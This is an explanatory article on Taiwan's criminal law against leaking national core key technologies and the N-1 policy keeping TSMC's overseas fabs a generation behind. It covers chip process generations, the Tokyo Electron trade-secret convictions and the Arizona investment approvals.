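# Taiwan's core key technology law and the N-1 rule for overseas chip fabs

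## Chip generations and why Taiwan guards the newest

Taiwan protects its lead in chipmaking with a criminal law and a policy on overseas factories. In 2022 the legislature amended the National Security Act to make it a serious crime to pass trade secrets in "national core key technologies", which the cabinet lists, to foreign parties. The law is meant to stop employees, suppliers and outsiders from taking a company's secrets. An engineer who sells the newest process of TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, to a foreign government commits this crime. The policy, known as the N-1 rule, limits what a company may do with its own secrets. Taiwanese chipmakers may use in their overseas factories only processes at least one generation behind the most advanced in Taiwan. TSMC would not be stealing anything if it took its newest process to its own site in Arizona, so the government relies on the Ministry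 of Economic Affairs' power to review large investments abroad.

TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its largest customers include Apple and Nvidia. Focus Taiwan reported that the research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the world foundry market at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026. That share covers both old and new kinds of chip, whereas the N-1 rule depends entirely on which kind is newest.

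### What a process generation is

A fab, or chip factory, builds chips in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. Machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch part of it away, and clean and measure the result. They repeat this cycle until the wafer has gone through many hundreds of steps. A process is the whole sequence plus the design rules that define which shapes the fab can make for customers. A process generation, or node, is a family of processes that packs in more or better transistors (the switches that do a chip's computing) than the previous one.

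For customers, moving to a new generation mainly means new design work. A company that moves to A14, TSMC's next generation, needs new design tools, ready-made circuit blocks and methods, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Within a generation, most of an old design carries over. TSMC describes its N4 process on its website as an enhanced version of N5 with compatible design rules, so N4 belongs to the N5 generation.

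The numbers in TSMC's generation names no longer measure any part of the transistor. The "N" labels use nanometres and the latest "A" labels use angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre. Decades ago, such a number gave the approximate length of part of the transistor. If N3 and N2 were still lengths of three and two nanometres, every feature would shrink by a third in both directions, and 2.25 times as many transistors would fit in the same area. TSMC's own figure, reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*, is 15% more transistors for a typical mix of circuits and up to 20% more for pure logic. Similarly, the numbers in A14 and A13 differ by 7%, but A13 is A14 scaled to 97% of its linear size, as chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

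A new generation lets chip designers choose between higher speed and lower power use. TSMC rates N2 as 10–15% faster than N3E, the improved version of N3, at the same power, or as using 25–30% less power at the same speed. A designer can take one of these gains or some of each, but not both in full. The previous step, from N5 to N3E, was larger. TSMC credits it with about 20% more speed or over 30% less power, and about 1.6 times the logic density. Density gains have since shrunk a good deal, but power savings have held up, and Wei again gave a figure of 25–30% for the coming step from N2 to A14.

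These percentages imply that, at equal speed, a chip on N3E needs roughly 33–43% more power than the same chip on N2. Combining the two steps, the same chip on N5 needs about twice as much power as on N2. These estimates are rough because TSMC's figures are for reference designs and real products vary. Still, the differences are large enough to matter to a customer with a fixed supply of electricity, such as a data-centre operator, when a fab is two generations behind rather than one.

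### TSMC's roadmap and N-minus notation

The table groups TSMC's main processes by generation, with dates for the start of volume production as they stood in late 2026.

| Generation | Volume production | Variants in the same family |
|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | N4 (2022), N4P (2023), N4X (2024) |
| N3 | 2022 | N3E (2023), N3P (2024), N3X (2025) |
| N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | N2P (planned for second half of 2026), A16 (2027), N2X (2027), N2U (2028) |
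| A14 | 2028 | A13 (2029), A12 (2029) |

Tom's Hardware describes A16 as essentially N2P with the power wiring moved to the back of the wafer, an arrangement that suits large data-centre chips, although its name suggests a step beyond N2. Wei also placed it in the "N2 family" on TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, and expected volume production in the second half of the year (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). By April, Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, had put production in 2027, explaining that the process would be ready in 2026 but that the timing of products depended on customers. Whether A16 should count as a separate generation under the overseas rule is disputed.

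The A14 date has been steadier. At the October 2026 earnings call, Wei repeated that risk production (trial manufacture before the process is fully proven) would begin in 2027 and volume production in 2028 (Chinese transcript in 华尔街见闻, *台积电法说会*, 2026). The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES estimates from construction progress and supply-chain information that volume production will begin in the first half of 2028 (*預估台積電A14於1H28量產 同年產能為英特爾14A 7.5倍以上*, 2026). TSMC (2026) calls A13 a "direct shrink" of A14 and A12 an enhancement of it, so neither starts a new generation.

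In N-minus notation, "N" is the most advanced generation in volume production in Taiwan, N-1 is the generation before it in the first column of the table, and N-2 is the one before that. This "N" is unrelated to the N in "N2". Since late 2025, N has been N2, so N3 is N-1 and N5 is N-2. TSMC plans to start N3 production at its second Arizona fab in the third quarter of 2027, when N2 will still be the newest generation in Taiwan. The Arizona fab will therefore be one generation behind, which satisfies an N-1 rule but would break an N-2 rule.

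The limit advances with each new generation that enters production in Taiwan. Once A14 enters volume production there in 2028, N2 becomes the N-1 generation and TSMC may take it abroad under the existing policy. A lag of one generation can also mean a lag of several years. N3 production began in Taiwan in 2022, nearly five years before the date planned for Arizona.

An N-1 rule reserves only a narrow band of TSMC's processes for Taiwan at any one time. In the third quarter of 2026, N2 brought in 8% of the company's wafer revenue, compared with 33% for 3-nanometre processes and 28% for 5-nanometre ones. TSMC may already make chips overseas using the processes that earn most of its revenue today. But N2 is growing fast, up from 3% a quarter earlier, and Wei expects it to become a larger and longer-lasting node than N3, and A14 to be larger still. The income that the rule reserves for Taiwan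 is therefore mostly income from the next few years.

### How much of the leading edge is in Taiwan

Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips is usually given as about 90%, but the figure needs some care. According to a call for proposals from the National Science and Technology Council, the government's research funder (國科會, *115年度「高效能晶片關鍵技術與創新應用計畫」徵求公告*, deadline 5 February 2026), Taiwan makes more than 70% of the world's chips in the 10-nanometre class and finer, and 90% in the 5-nanometre class and finer. The same paragraph cites a research institute for its industrial output statistics but gives no source for the two shares. The German broadcaster DW gives a similar figure, over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, but its figure is for TSMC and so includes wafers from the company's Arizona fab, which Taiwan's share excludes.

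Taiwan's share is lower under a looser definition of "advanced". Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* cites TrendForce estimates that Taiwan had 68% of the world's production capacity for 16/14-nanometre processes and finer, and 80% for processes that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the smallest patterns. Evertiq's *Taiwan’s foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%* dates these estimates to 2023. TrendForce expected the 68% share to fall to 60% by 2027 as other countries subsidised their own fabs.

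TSMC also has competitors in the newest class. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre products to market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was due in the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Because the names are not measurements, one company's "2-nanometre" chip may not match another's, and the first company to market may not produce in quantity. DIGITIMES forecasts that TSMC's A14 capacity in 2028 will be more than 7.5 times that of Intel's rival process, 14A. Around nine-tenths is a reasonable estimate of Taiwan's share of chips in the 5-nanometre class and finer at the start of 2026, but it is an official's round number, not a published count, and growing output in Arizona and from rivals should lower it.

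### What a company must know to run a process

TSMC buys most of its production machines from a small group of suppliers, including ASML in the Netherlands, Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. These suppliers also sell to Samsung and Intel, so better machines explain little of TSMC's lead over those two companies. TSMC plans to reach A14, A13 and A12 without High-NA, the newest kind of EUV scanner, which Intel intends to use for 14A. Zhang credited TSMC's research engineers, who "continue to find a way" to get more from the current machines.

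Much of what those engineers know is in recipes. A recipe sets the conditions for a machine at one step, such as the temperature, pressure, gas mix and flow, dose of light, and duration. Hundreds of recipes have to work in sequence, and a small change at one step can ruin a layer that another machine adds weeks later. Engineers also keep records of how to adjust each machine and when to service it, because even two etching tools of the same model behave differently, and both drift as their parts wear.

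The third body of knowledge is yield data. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and engineers raise it by tracing each kind of defect to its cause. TSMC tracked N2 yield with a 256-megabit memory test chip. Average yield rose from around 35% in April 2023 to around 70% in March 2024, according to AnandTech's *TSMC performance and yields of 2nm on track* (2024). A year later it was above 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025).

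In the simplest model of yield, TSMC's engineers cut defects roughly tenfold in two years to raise the yield from 35% to 90%. The model is Y = e^(−AD), where Y is the yield, A is the area of the chip and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. A yield of 35% corresponds to about one fatal defect per test chip, and a yield of 90% to about one for every ten. Low defect rates matter more for larger chips. At the defect rate that gives a 90% yield for the test chip, a chip eight times its size would work only about 43% of the time. The processors used for AI are among the largest chips that fabs make.

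Wei told analysts in July 2026 that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping up production now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts". Wei has an interest in discouraging talk of competitors, but the yield record for N2 is consistent with the claim. A competitor with TSMC's files would still have to build fabs and win customers, but it could skip many of the failed experiments and would know which approaches were worth trying.

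The files are also far easier to move than the machines. An EUV scanner is about the size of a bus, and its maker's own staff have to install and maintain it. A recipe is a page of numbers that an employee can photograph on a screen, and an engineer who changes jobs remembers much of it. Know-how can also leak through suppliers, whose engineers need to see how a fab uses a machine in order to tune it. Park notes in *Law as a Silicon Shield* that Taiwanese prosecutors have already brought several cases over know-how for 2-nanometre-class manufacturing.

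A leaked recipe is of limited use because TSMC's engineers wrote it for particular machines in a particular fab. A Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy EUV scanners because of export controls could not simply follow it. A company transfers know-how best when it sends all of it, along with the people who use it. TSMC has done this in Arizona, where volume production began at the end of 2024. Wei said in January 2026 that defect density there was almost equal to Taiwan's. So even an effective law against theft cannot by itself keep the newest process in Taiwan.

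## The criminal law against leaking core key technologies

### Gaps in the Trade Secrets Act

Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act of 1996 at first gave owners only civil claims against people who stole their secrets. The legislature added two crimes in 2013. Taking or misusing a trade secret for unlawful gain, or to harm its owner, carries up to five years in prison. Doing so with intent to use the secret abroad carries one to ten years. The Act defines a trade secret as information that people in the field do not generally know, that has economic value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect.

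楊 (2024), a Taipei prosecutor, describes several gaps in these provisions in *營業秘密保護之研究*. Prosecutors can pursue the basic offence only if the owner files a complaint, and the owner may drop the complaint against one suspect while keeping it against others. Lawmakers meant this to reward suspects who named the people behind a theft. In practice, companies often used the threat of prosecution to win compensation, so the state's interest in a case could depend on a private settlement. The overseas offence needed no complaint, but it depended on where the thief meant to use the secret, not whom the thief served. An agent of a foreign government could therefore avoid the heavier penalty by setting up a company in Taiwan and using the secret there.

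The overseas offence also did not apply to people who committed it outside Taiwan. Under the Criminal Code, most crimes that Taiwanese citizens commit abroad fall under Taiwanese law only if the minimum sentence is at least three years, and the minimum for this offence was one year.

Prosecutors had trouble bringing and winning trade secret cases. According to 楊, they closed investigations of 47 people in 2014 and 352 in 2020, but brought charges in only about 26% of cases. Courts convicted 63 of the 85 defendants they tried from 2018 to 2020, or 74%, compared with about 96% for prosecutions of all kinds.

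### Four forbidden acts and two new offences

The legislature passed the amendments to the National Security Act on 20 May 2022. Article 3 forbids four acts involving trade secrets in a national core key technology:

- obtaining the secret by theft, embezzlement, fraud, duress, unauthorised copying or other improper means, or using or leaking it afterwards;
- copying, using or leaking a secret that one already knows or holds, without authorisation or beyond its limits;
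- keeping or hiding a secret after the owner has asked for its deletion or destruction;
- obtaining, using or leaking a secret while knowing that someone else has handled it in one of these ways.

The Trade Secrets Act contains almost the same list, as the law professor 章 (2023) points out in *保護？還是管制？*. The new elements are the kind of secret and the offender's purpose. Economic espionage means committing one of the four acts for a foreign country, China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force, for a body that one of them set up or substantially controls, or for a person they sent. The extraterritorial use offence means committing one of the acts with intent to use the secret outside Taiwan. It requires no foreign principal and, despite its name, no actual use abroad. Together with the older crimes, these two form a scale of four offences.

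| Offence | What prosecutors must prove besides a forbidden act | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic trade secret offence | Intent to gain unlawfully or to harm the owner | Up to 5 years | NT$1–10 million |
| Overseas trade secret offence | The same, plus intent to use the secret outside Taiwan | 1–10 years | NT$3–50 million |
| Extraterritorial use offence | A core key technology, and intent to use the secret outside Taiwan | 3–10 years | NT$5–50 million |
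| Economic espionage | A core key technology, and acting for a foreign principal | 5–12 years | NT$5–100 million |

Under Article 8, a judge may add a fine to the prison term. The highest fine, NT$100 million, was worth about US$3.2 million in late 2023. If the offender gained more than the maximum fine, the judge may set a fine of two to ten times the gain. Someone who made NT$200 million from economic espionage could therefore be fined between NT$400 million and NT$2 billion. Attempting either offence is also a crime. When employees commit either offence in the course of their work, the employer must also pay a fine, unless its representative made every effort to prevent the crime.

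Article 8 also lets a judge reduce or waive the sentence of an offender who surrenders, and requires the judge to waive it if the surrender exposes accomplices or averts serious harm to the country. Offenders who confess during the investigation and at every trial can also get a shorter sentence.

The minimum sentences of three and five years both meet the Criminal Code's threshold for conduct abroad, which closes that gap in the law. Prosecutors also no longer need a complaint from the owner. But all four acts go against the owner's wishes in some way, so a company that moves its own technology to an overseas fab commits neither offence.

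Cases start in the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court and can be appealed only to the Supreme Court, whereas ordinary trade secret cases pass through three levels of court.

### Approval for travel to China

The legislature amended a companion law, the Cross-Strait Act, on the same day. That act governs dealings between Taiwan and mainland China. People who work on core key technologies with government funding must now get approval before they travel to China, and this requirement lasts for three years after the work ends. *Amendments to the National Security Act*, by the law firm Lee and Li, says a committee from the Ministry of the Interior, the National Security Bureau and other agencies decides whether to grant approval. The fine for going without approval is NT$2–10 million.

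Under a separate regulation on funded projects, the rule applies only when public money covers more than half of a project's cost. The funding agency gives the immigration authorities the names of the project leader and of staff with access to the secrets, and informs those people. Engineers on research that TSMC alone funds therefore do not need this approval.

### How a technology gets onto the list

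The two offences protect only technologies that the cabinet has listed. A technology qualifies only if its outflow would seriously harm national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development, and if it meets at least one of two criteria. The first is that it should be controlled because of international conventions, defence needs or the protection of critical infrastructure. The second is that it can give Taiwan a leading technology or greatly strengthen an important industry. A technology can therefore qualify without any military use, and the list includes methods for single-sex breeding in fish farming.

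The National Science and Technology Council runs the selection of core key technologies under its listing regulations (*國家核心關鍵技術認定辦法*). Government bodies that fund or carry out research must regularly look for candidates and put them to a panel of experts. An office at the council then passes proposals to a review council of 21 to 27 members, chaired by the minister in charge. Its members come from research agencies, defence and intelligence bodies, the justice system, universities and industry, and decide by majority vote. The cabinet announces the result and sends it to the legislature for the record. The responsible ministries must review their entries each year, and a company that holds a listed technology may ask for a change.

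The first list of core key technologies, dated 5 December 2023, had 22 items. Lee and Li's *Announcement of National Core Key Technologies* lists them in English. The version in force since 31 December 2024 has 32 items, and Taiwan's national academy still cited it as the latest in October 2025 (中央研究院, 2025). The ten additions include quantum bits, rocket propulsion, batteries and several kinds of chip.

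The main chip entry, number 19 in the list that 曾 and 黃 (2025) reproduce in *台灣國家安全法與國家核心關鍵技術*, covers "IC manufacturing technology for processes of 14 nanometres and below" and "its key gas, chemical and equipment technology". Entry 20 covers "heterogeneous integration packaging technology", which joins processor dies and memory into one working module. It includes wafer-level packaging, silicon photonics packaging (which joins chips to optical links) and the special materials and equipment they need. Both entries have been on the list from the start. Newer entries cover "high-performance chip design technology for AI computing", circuits that connect small dies at high bandwidth, and power and radio chips made of gallium nitride or silicon carbide.

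The 14-nanometre threshold is fixed, whereas the limit on overseas fabs moves with each new generation. N5, N3 and N2 all fall within the entry, so selling N5 or N2 recipes to a foreign government is a crime, even though TSMC itself may use N5 abroad. Process names are not measurements, so a literal reading covers a rival's 14-nanometre process but not a comparable one called "16-nanometre".

### When the offences took effect

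The legislature passed the new crimes in 2022, and many accounts date them to that year, but they did not take effect then. Article 20 let the cabinet choose when the amended Act would start, and it did so in stages. The paragraphs that define core key technologies and provide for the list took effect on 28 April 2023. A "second phase" followed on 1 December. The Ministry of Justice's notice on that phase (法務部's *國家安全法部分條文自112年12月1日施行*) covers counterfeit or Chinese-made military supplies and the trial of people who build organisations for foreign powers, but does not mention the two trade secret offences.

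In the week after the first list came out, the cabinet announced that the two offences had taken effect, as Chung reported in *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison*. They therefore date from December 2023, and could not have applied to anyone before 5 December because no technology was listed until then.

### TSMC and Tokyo Electron

The first verdict under the new provisions concerned Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker that supplies TSMC. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC to work for it. According to the indictment, between 2023 and 2025 Chen repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, for technical secrets, which the group photographed. Tokyo Electron could use the material to improve its etching machines. Chen wanted to get those machines approved for volume production at TSMC's 2-nanometre etching steps and win more orders.

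Prosecutors charged the three engineers on 27 August 2025. They later charged Tokyo Electron too, saying it was responsible for supervising Chen. After finding that a Tokyo Electron hard drive held secrets covered by the 14-nanometre entry, they brought further charges against Chen, another TSMC engineer named Chen Wei-chieh, and a Tokyo Electron employee named Lu Yi-yin.

The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave its verdict in April 2026. 謝 (2026), in *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*, reports these outcomes:

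| Defendant | Convicted of | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Five offences, including the overseas offence in the Trade Secrets Act | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | Extraterritorial use offence | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | Extraterritorial use offence and the overseas trade secret offence | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | Extraterritorial use offence | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Destroying evidence | 10 months, suspended for three years |
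| Tokyo Electron | Liability for its employee | Suspended for three years; must pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury |

On 30 July 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh, which made their sentences final. Wu, Ko, the company and the prosecutors had not appealed. Lu's appeal was still pending. Lu had deleted photographs Chen Li-ming had taken of TSMC secrets. When the files reappeared, for reasons that remain unclear, Lu told Tokyo Electron, which informed the investigators.

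Ko's two-year sentence is below the three-year minimum for the offence, so the court must have found a ground for reducing it, such as a confession. The offences may be mixed partly because the conduct began in 2023, and anything the group took before the first list came out could only be an ordinary trade secret.

None of the reported convictions is for economic espionage, although 曾 and 黃 described the investigation in those terms in August 2025. Prosecutors had to prove intent to use the secrets outside Taiwan, but not a link between Tokyo Electron and the Japanese state. The court found that intent even though the purpose was to sell machines to TSMC. Liberty Times Net reported that when the amendments passed, the legislator Chao Tien-lin argued that they would "make Taiwan a model student in a clean supply chain system". The debate was largely about China, but Article 3 treats all foreign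 countries alike, and the best-documented convictions concern a supplier from a friendly country.

### Cases without a verdict

On 20 July 2026, prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for China, according to James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*. The alleged link to China is a company there that analyses semiconductor materials. Prosecutors say they discovered the case while investigating a suspected spy network with ties to China's military. No court has tested these accusations yet. To convict anyone of economic espionage, a court would have to find that the person acted for a Chinese principal, which the Tokyo Electron case did not require.

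Lo Wei-jen, a senior vice president at TSMC, retired in July 2025 and then joined the American company Intel. In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo over the suspected transfer of trade secrets to Intel, and prosecutors searched Lo's homes on suspicion of an offence under the National Security Act. Intel rejected the allegations, and prosecutors had not charged Lo at that point. If they did, the extraterritorial use offence would be the easier one to prove, because they would not need to show that Intel, a private company, acted for the American government.

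### Disputes over the law

章 calls the new provisions "blank" criminal law, because the legislature created the crime and left the cabinet to decide what it covers. An announcement can make an engineer's conduct a more serious offence without a vote in the legislature. In February 2023 the Chinese National Federation of Industries, a business group, raised a related concern and asked for a minimum number of industry experts on the review council and a duty to invite affected companies to its meetings. The regulations require neither, though each proposal must include the views of industry and other interested parties.

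The Act itself sets the criteria, the list is public, and prosecutors must still prove that the information was a trade secret. These safeguards limit the cabinet's power, but they do not make every entry clear. "Key" equipment technology for 14-nanometre processes could mean many things, and a supplier's engineer cannot tell from the list alone which files it includes. Under the regulations, ministries are to help companies with such questions, so how well companies understand the list depends largely on the quality of that help.

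The burden of proof is a problem mainly for economic espionage. Foreign intelligence services rarely leave written instructions, and a company that acts for one may look like any other. 劉 (2022), a prosecutor who studied American enforcement for *營業秘密之保護與經濟間諜之研究*, expected this burden to be high and recommended finding ways to lighten it. The extraterritorial use offence partly solves the problem, because prosecutors can charge it instead when they can show a plan to use the secret abroad but not a foreign principal. It does not help when an agent uses the secret inside Taiwan and prosecutors cannot prove the foreign backing. 劉 also suggested making earlier stages of the crime punishable, which would catch more plots before any secret left a company but would also punish people who had not yet taken anything.

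章 had the opposite worry, that the extraterritorial use offence would have nothing left to cover, because any use of stolen chip technology abroad benefits the country where it happens and so might count as economic espionage. The Tokyo Electron verdict suggests otherwise, since the court applied this lesser offence to a private foreign company without treating a benefit to Japanese industry as work for the Japanese state.

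The shorter route through the courts is harder to defend. Its purpose is to bring sensitive cases before specialist judges quickly, and the Tokyo Electron case went from the first indictment to a final ruling in eleven months. But 章 warned that a case may begin as espionage and be reduced to an ordinary trade secret offence after the defendant has already lost a level of appeal. Chen Li-ming, whose convictions included an ordinary offence, had only one appeal. Since August 2023 the same specialist court has also heard ordinary trade secret cases, which still go through all three levels, so the need for specialist judges does not by itself explain why espionage cases get one level fewer.

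Engineers also have reason to worry about their freedom to change jobs. Someone who has spent ten years on etching at TSMC will carry that knowledge to a foreign competitor, and the Act does not define where general skill ends and a protected secret begins. Lee and Li report that, according to officials, the list is not meant to affect normal business or technical exchange. The laws partly support this, since neither forbids anyone to work for a foreign company and the travel rule covers only staff on publicly funded projects. But the convictions so far involved people who copied specific material, so they do not show how a court would treat an engineer who carries the knowledge only in memory. That engineer faces at least three years in prison if a court finds that the knowledge was a listed secret taken for use abroad.

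## The rule that keeps overseas fabs a generation or more behind

The National Security Act does not stop TSMC from taking its own processes abroad, so the government relies on the overseas investment review, in which the Ministry of Economic Affairs can approve a large investment, refuse it or attach conditions. The review was designed for money leaving Taiwan, and ministers have added the limit on process generations as a matter of policy.

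### From fabs in China to fabs anywhere

The idea of a fixed lag comes from Taiwan's rules on investment in China. When the government first let chipmakers build fabs there, in 2002, it restricted them to 8-inch wafers and processes of 0.25 micrometres or coarser, well behind what they used at home. In 2015 it allowed 12-inch fabs too, if their process was at least one generation behind the company's best in Taiwan. TSMC won approval for a 16-nanometre fab in Nanjing under that condition in 2016. When the fab opened in 2018, the company was already making 7-nanometre chips in Taiwan.

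These limits rest on the Cross-Strait Act, so they apply only to China. The lawyer Chen Yen-po told Focus Taiwan in November 2025 that Nanjing is the only TSMC fab abroad under specific restrictions, and that the company's other foreign investments are largely unregulated. That fairly describes the limits on technology, but large investments in other countries do need approval. ASIL's *Corporate Double Exposure*, a legal analysis of the 2025 reform, points out that Taiwan has long weighed national security alongside industrial policy when it reviews such investments.

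### Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation

Until the reform, the review depended only on the size of the investment. Companies needed approval before investing more than NT$1.5 billion (about US$46 million) abroad and reported smaller investments afterwards, an official of the ministry's Department of Investment Review told the Taipei Times (2025). Any modern fab costs far more than that, so TSMC already had to apply.

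The amendments, promulgated on 7 May 2025, widen the review. According to the text in the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025), a company or limited partnership must apply before it invests in certain countries, in certain industries or technologies, or above a certain amount. The ministry is to fill in all of these by regulation, including the amount. It may refuse an investment in whole or in part, or attach conditions, on any of four grounds:

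- it affects national security;
- it harms Taiwan's economic development;
- it affects the government's compliance with international agreements;
- the applicant has broken labour rules and caused a major dispute that is still unresolved.

The ministry can also order corrections or, in serious cases, withdrawal of the investment if the overseas business meets one of the four grounds after the investment is complete. This matters for chips because a fab can change its process without new money from Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary could buy new machines with its own earnings or borrowed money, and a review of capital transfers alone would not detect the change.

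The penalties in Article 67-3 are small. A company that invests without approval faces a fine of NT$50,000 to NT$1 million, and the ministry may order it to stop or withdraw. If it ignores that order or breaches a condition of its approval, the ministry can repeatedly fine it NT$500,000 to NT$10 million. The maximum single fine was worth about US$308,000 in spring 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* observed that such sums would hardly affect a company with TSMC's investment plans. An engineer convicted of economic espionage can be imprisoned and fined ten times the maximum for a company under Article 67-3.

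The government has stronger leverage over TSMC outside the statute. TSMC needs land, water, electricity and permits for its fabs in Taiwan, and the government's National Development Fund owns about 6% of the company. If the government refused an overseas fab before construction, the parent company could not lawfully send the money, which would also hurt TSMC far more than a fine.

Even these modest new powers do not seem to be in force. The legislature left the start date of Articles 22 and 67-3 to the cabinet, and the ministry said it would revise its regulations before the cabinet announced one. It allowed six months for the revision, which made late 2025 the earliest likely start. In November 2025 Chen said the ministry had not yet updated the regulations, and the law guide Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026) describes the date for Article 22 as still to be decided. The cabinet does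 not appear to have set one since. TSMC's applications therefore seem to fall under the older review, which has no comparable fines and takes its grounds for refusal from ministry regulations.

### What ministers have said

Neither Article 22 nor Article 67-3 mentions N-1, N-2 or any other measure of chip generations. The ministry could write a generation limit into the regulations that define a "certain technology", or make one a condition of a particular approval. Outside the rules on China, no published regulation appears to contain such a limit. The rule for Arizona is based on statements by ministers and their deputies, who have disagreed with one another.

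In November 2024 J.W. Kuo, then economy minister, told legislators that TSMC could not yet make 2-nanometre chips abroad because Taiwan had rules to protect its technology. Two months later he called the limits "old-time rules" and said private companies should make their own decisions. After TSMC announced a much larger investment in the United States in early March 2025, the ministry denied any involvement and said the decision was TSMC's, according to a critic quoted by Focus Taiwan.

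Premier Cho Jung-tai said the opposite that spring, confirming that an N-1 rule would apply to TSMC's planned production in the United States. The amended Article 22, which press reports presented as the way to enforce the rule, allows the ministry to refuse a fab that breaks N-1 but does not require it to.

In late 2025 Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister at the National Science and Technology Council, described a stricter N-2 rule. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* presented it as a policy under consideration. Lin's council manages the list of core key technologies, while the economics ministry decides on investments abroad. Chou Yu-hsin, an official at that ministry, said only that it would examine future American projects under existing law and that projects above certain thresholds needed review.

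Lin's own example was hard to reconcile with N-2. Lin said that if TSMC developed a 1.2- or 1.4-nanometre process in Taiwan, only its 1.6-nanometre process could go abroad. TSMC calls these processes A12, A14 and A16. A16 is only one generation behind both A14 and A12, because A12 belongs to the A14 generation.

After TSMC announced a further increase in its American plans in July 2026, the cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). It also said it respected companies' decisions to expand in the United States, according to Chuang's *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home* (2026). The cabinet didn't specify how many generations behind overseas fabs must stay, so its position is consistent with both N-1 and N-2, and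 no later statement appears to have settled which applies.

N-1 describes the policy in practice better than N-2 does. The premier endorsed N-1, and the ministry in charge of the review has not publicly adopted N-2. TSMC has also kept its 2027 plan for N3 in Arizona, which appears to conflict with N-2.

### Testing the Arizona fabs

TSMC's first Arizona fab makes N4 chips, its second is to make N3, and its third is meant for N2 and A16, which TSMC has publicly targeted for the end of the decade. Whether each fab complies depends on how long the required lag is, whether A16 counts as part of the N2 generation, and whether A14 has entered volume production in Taiwan, which TSMC plans for 2028.

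The table gives the number of generations by which each process trails the newest one in Taiwan.

| Process in Arizona | When tested | Lag if A16 is part of N2 | Lag if A16 is a new generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | Late 2026 | 2: meets both rules | 2: meets both rules |
| N3 | Third quarter of 2027 | 1: meets N-1 only | 2: meets both rules |
| N3 | After A14 starts | 2: meets both rules | 3: meets both rules |
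| N2 | Just before A14 starts | 0: breaks both rules | 1: meets N-1 only |
| N2 | After A14 starts | 1: meets N-1 only | 2: meets both rules |
| A16 | Just before A14 starts | 0: breaks both rules | 0: breaks both rules |
| A16 | After A14 starts | 1: meets N-1 only | 1: meets N-1 only |

The last column assumes that A16 is already in volume production in Taiwan on each date from 2027 onwards. TSMC has given 2027 as the start year but has not named a month. If A16 starts later than the Arizona N3 line, N3 will at first be only one generation behind under either count.

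Both rules are looser if A16 counts as a new generation. Under N-1, N2 could go abroad as soon as A16 entered production in Taiwan, without waiting for A14. The effect is larger under N-2, where N2 could leave in 2028. TSMC, however, describes A16 as part of the N2 family. On that reading, N-2 would keep N2 in Taiwan until the generation after A14 arrives. TSMC's recent generations have come two to three years apart, which suggests 2030 or 2031.

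The choice matters much less for N3. If A14 enters production in the first half of 2028, as forecast, the Arizona N3 line would breach an N-2 rule for about a year at most.

The rule also does not specify when a fab's compliance is tested. When the ministry approved TSMC's first Arizona investment in December 2020, the planned fab was to use N5, a 5-nanometre process that was then the company's newest in production. The project would have broken even N-1 if judged that day. By the time the fab opened, N3 had been in production in Taiwan for about two years, and the project complied. The ministry has to decide on a fab years before it opens, so any generation limit depends on a forecast of what TSMC will be making in Taiwan by then. If A14 were late, a fab approved on the assumption that A14 would be on time could break the rule when it opened.

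### Approvals so far

On 2 July 2026 the ministry approved TSMC's plan to put US$20 billion of capital into its Arizona subsidiary for a 12-inch fab and an advanced packaging plant. This was the sixth approval for the subsidiary and brought the total to US$44 billion, according to CNA's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026). The total, counted from December 2020, was unchanged in late September, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). The ministry is not known to have refused any TSMC investment in Arizona.

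The description of the July project does not show which rule, if any, the ministry applied, because TSMC uses 12-inch wafers for every process from N5 to A14. The same meeting also dealt with investments unrelated to chipmaking technology. *台積電亞利桑那新廠獲准再注資200億美元 總投資額達440億* (何, 2026) lists US$1 billion for an offshore subsidiary of the memory maker Nanya, mainly for dollar deposits, and £143 million for an insurer's property-leasing business in Jersey.

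The lack of refusals is weak evidence of how strict the review is. Officials may approve every application, or TSMC may discuss its plans with them beforehand and apply only for what they will accept. Only about a sixth of the US$265 billion that TSMC plans to invest in the United States has been approved, so the ministry will have many more chances to object.

### Whether the rule holds TSMC back

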